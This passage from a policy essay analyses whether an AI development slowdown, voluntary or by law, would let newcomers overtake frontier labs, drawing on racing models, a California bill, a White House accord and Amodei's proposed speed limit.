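| Race | 18 months | 57 months | 2% |
| Slow down by a year | 30 months | 57 months | 4% |
| Keep to the 69-month pace | 69 months | 57 months | 45% |

If the prize is $20 billion, a newcomer needs at least a 15 per cent chance of winning it to break even, so entry loses money on average when the leaders race or slow down by a year. If the leaders keep to the 69-month pace and the newcomer doesn't, entry makes money even at the 36 per cent threshold. The 45 per cent estimate is probably too high, because other newcomers could enter and the leaders could speed up if they expected someone to enter. Still, it suggests that a slowdown of several years would need to cover newcomers, while one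 of a few months would not.

Most supporters of a slowdown seem to want a short one. In July 2026, more than 1,000 employees of frontier AI companies signed a letter asking the American government to support the development of tools to pace automated AI development. In *The Pacing of the Frontier*, Mowshowitz quotes Dean Ball, a signatory, as saying that most of the signatories he knows have a temporary slowdown in mind. Ball also expects the pace during the slowdown to be much faster than today's. A start-up that needs eighteen months to hire, build and train would gain little from such a slowdown.

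### If one company stops

When one leading developer stops, its existing rivals replace it long before a newcomer could. Gan calculates that if one of the three laboratories slowed to the common-rule pace, the other two would cut their research share only from 50 to 35 per cent. The chance of catastrophe would fall from 75 to 57 per cent, about a quarter of the fall under a common rule.

A company that stopped would also lose its customers quickly, and one with computing contracts like Anthropic's would still have to pay for its data centres. Fortune (2026) reports that Anthropic has already loosened its safety policy, citing political and competitive changes, and now commits to matching its rivals' safety efforts.

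### If all the leaders stop voluntarily

At the World Economic Forum in January 2026, an interviewer asked Demis Hassabis, the head of Google DeepMind, whether he would support a pause if every competitor paused too. Hassabis said "I think so", and Amodei agreed but doubted that anyone could enforce it. Fudenberg and Koh (2026), in *Racing to Ruin*, study two firms in this position. Once the danger outweighs the profit from a better model, each firm wants to stop if the other does. Both stop if each can see immediately that the other has stopped. They may race until disaster strikes if each learns of the other's decision only after a delay, or if each thinks the other is probably a firm that will never stop.

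Fudenberg and Koh's model doesn't include newcomers, but an unrestrained newcomer would resemble the firm in it that never stops. Leaders who expect a newcomer to overtake them have less reason to stop. However, the danger in this model depends only on the most advanced firm, so a newcomer adds none until it passes the others. The leaders could therefore pause, watch their followers and resume if one got close. The chance that they would resume would also discourage investors, because the newcomer could lose the prize just as it was about to win it.

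A pause on these terms might be short because Moonshot, only about three months behind, could catch up even if no new company entered. After that, Moonshot would have to explore with far less computing power than the leaders have, so progress would probably slow but not stop. The replacement argument is strongest in this case, but the first replacements would be existing followers.

### If a law binds everyone

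A law that limits every developer's pace removes the reward for replacing the leaders. A newcomer can still catch up, but then it has to obey the same limit. The law can apply to companies that don't yet exist, whereas a voluntary agreement covers only those that join. A national law doesn't bind foreign developers, though, and having no stronger American models to copy would only partly slow them.

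A law's details determine which newcomers it covers. *Analyzing SB 27* (Lifland, Halstead and colleagues, 2026) describes a bill that Senator Josh Becker introduced in California in December. The bill would cap the share of computing power that very large developers can use for frontier research and make them wait before using a new model to automate that research. A developer counts as very large if it has trained a model with more than 10²⁵ FLOP and spent over $1 billion, including staff costs, on frontier research in the past year.

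A newcomer with a $500 million budget would be exempt. One that needed $3.1 billion for research compute and $1 billion for staff would have to spread that spending over more than four years to stay exempt, which is probably too slow to reach the frontier. The waiting rule could even help small newcomers, because it lets a large developer sell its new model to customers during the wait. An exempt start-up could apparently use that model for research before its developer could.

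Gan suggests removing the reward for speed in a different way, by having every laboratory publish its findings on capabilities immediately. Nobody could then get ahead, and in Gan's model, laboratories would slow to the coordinated pace. Newcomers would get the published know-how too but couldn't gain a lead from it. Gan acknowledges that real open releases fall short of this because laboratories publish late and keep some research private.

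### The White House Accord

On 29 September 2026 President Trump signed the White House Accord on Super Intelligence with the heads of five AI developers (Anthropic, Google, Meta, OpenAI and xAI) and the chip maker Nvidia. Mascellino (2026), in *Trump, Six AI Giants Sign 'Super Intelligence' Safety Accord*, describes the accord as voluntary. Each company agrees to monitor its models for dangerous abilities, set up a team to check that its controls work, hire an outside auditor and have an independent board committee oversee the results. Basu (2026), in *Trump's AI "constitution" crowns day of accelerating ambition*, sums up the terms as "Press ahead, project optimism and police yourselves." The accord contains no penalties and no limit on the speed of development.

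The accord changes almost nothing for a newcomer that doesn't sign. The leaders keep advancing, so the newcomer gets no opportunity to take their place, and it has no audits to pay for. Nvidia, which supplies the chips, signed the accord, but none of the commitments restricts whom it sells to.

Gan concludes that the accord would not slow the race. Audits might lead the companies to do more safety work, but each would gain as much from speed as before. If every laboratory raised the share of computing it devotes to safety from 5 to 25 per cent, the chance of catastrophe in the model would fall from 75 to 54 per cent, and the laboratories would respond by racing harder.

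The accord's text allows these commitments to become law later, which would add a fixed cost for newcomers. If the audits and extra staff cost $20 million a year, that would be trivial for a company spending $3.1 billion on research compute, but twice what Mirendil spent on computing to train its coding model. Such a law would discourage cheap experiments more than serious attempts at the frontier, unless it exempted small developers.

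### Amodei's proposals

In *We Must Pace the Frontier, Part 2*, Amodei (2026) proposes a law with five elements: risk assessments, testing and auditing, outside evaluators who work inside the companies, a speed limit on AI that improves AI, and measures to pace the frontier as a whole. Amodei rejects a full pause as infeasible and undesirable, partly because authoritarian states might then build powerful AI first.

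The speed limit would make developers wait 60 to 90 days before using a new frontier model to help build the next one. Parekh (2026), in *AI*, contrasts this with Anthropic's self-imposed wait of 14 days. The Straits Times' *Anthropic CEO Amodei outlines plan to put ‘speed limit’ on AI* (2026) adds that the 14-day wait could grow. Anthropic has also delayed the pre-training of its next model by at least six weeks, from November to January. These delays are too short for a new company to enter, but existing rivals could use them to gain ground.

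A legal waiting period would both help and hurt newcomers. Incumbents can normally use their best models for research before anyone else, and the wait would reduce that advantage. But a newcomer that reached the frontier would have to wait too. If it had rented 160,000 H100s for its training run, keeping them for another 90 days would cost about $700 million, as much as the run itself. An incumbent could use its chips to serve millions of customers in the meantime, but a newcomer might have few customers to serve.

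The audits and evaluators would add fixed costs, as they would under a legal version of the accord. These costs are small compared with that of a frontier attempt, so they probably wouldn't decide whether a well-funded newcomer enters. Amodei also supports tighter controls on chip exports, which would raise costs for Chinese newcomers much more. None of these measures is law yet, and *Dario Amodei Again Urges Congress to Regulate AI* (Terry, 2026) reports little enthusiasm for them outside Anthropic.

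### Whether the rules would protect incumbents

Critics suspect the leaders want rules that would preserve their lead. Karpf points out that Amodei's company is winning the race it wants to slow down. A blog post, *Anthropic self-improvement, pause* (2026), calls it "pretty convenient" for a company to have its competitors pause while it takes in billions of dollars, since that revenue would continue.

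OpenAI's finances give this some support, since the company spent far more on research than it earned from GPT-5 after serving costs. If every developer stopped working on new models, much of that spending would end while the revenue continued. Parekh notes that Anthropic's shares rose about 8 per cent in early trading on the day Amodei announced the waiting period, but one morning's trading is weak evidence of what investors thought the rules would do.

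Stopping frontier development wouldn't protect the leaders' profits for long. Open-weight developers would catch up within months, and customers could then get the same capability for a fraction of the price. A rule that slows everyone by the same proportion would protect the leaders better, because their rivals would take longer to close the gap.

Some of Amodei's proposals would also be odd choices for a company seeking protection. Mowshowitz (2026), in *On Dario’s Second Pacing the Frontier Essay*, quotes him as saying that states should be free to go further than federal law in most areas, and that obeying safety rules should not shield companies from lawsuits. Karpf agrees with him that commercial incentives can cause a race to the bottom, but objects to letting the industry police itself. That objection is a reason for someone else to write the rules. The accord is more open to this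 criticism because its signatories plan to meet regularly to set safety standards, which Gan notes may raise antitrust concerns.

Lawmakers can protect newcomers by exempting small developers, but an exempt developer could undo the slowdown. The California bill's $1 billion threshold limits that risk as long as overtaking the leaders costs several billion dollars. Magic says its methods cut the compute for pre-training more than tenfold. If methods like these also work at the frontier, a newcomer might overtake the leaders while still exempt, and lawmakers would have to lower the threshold.
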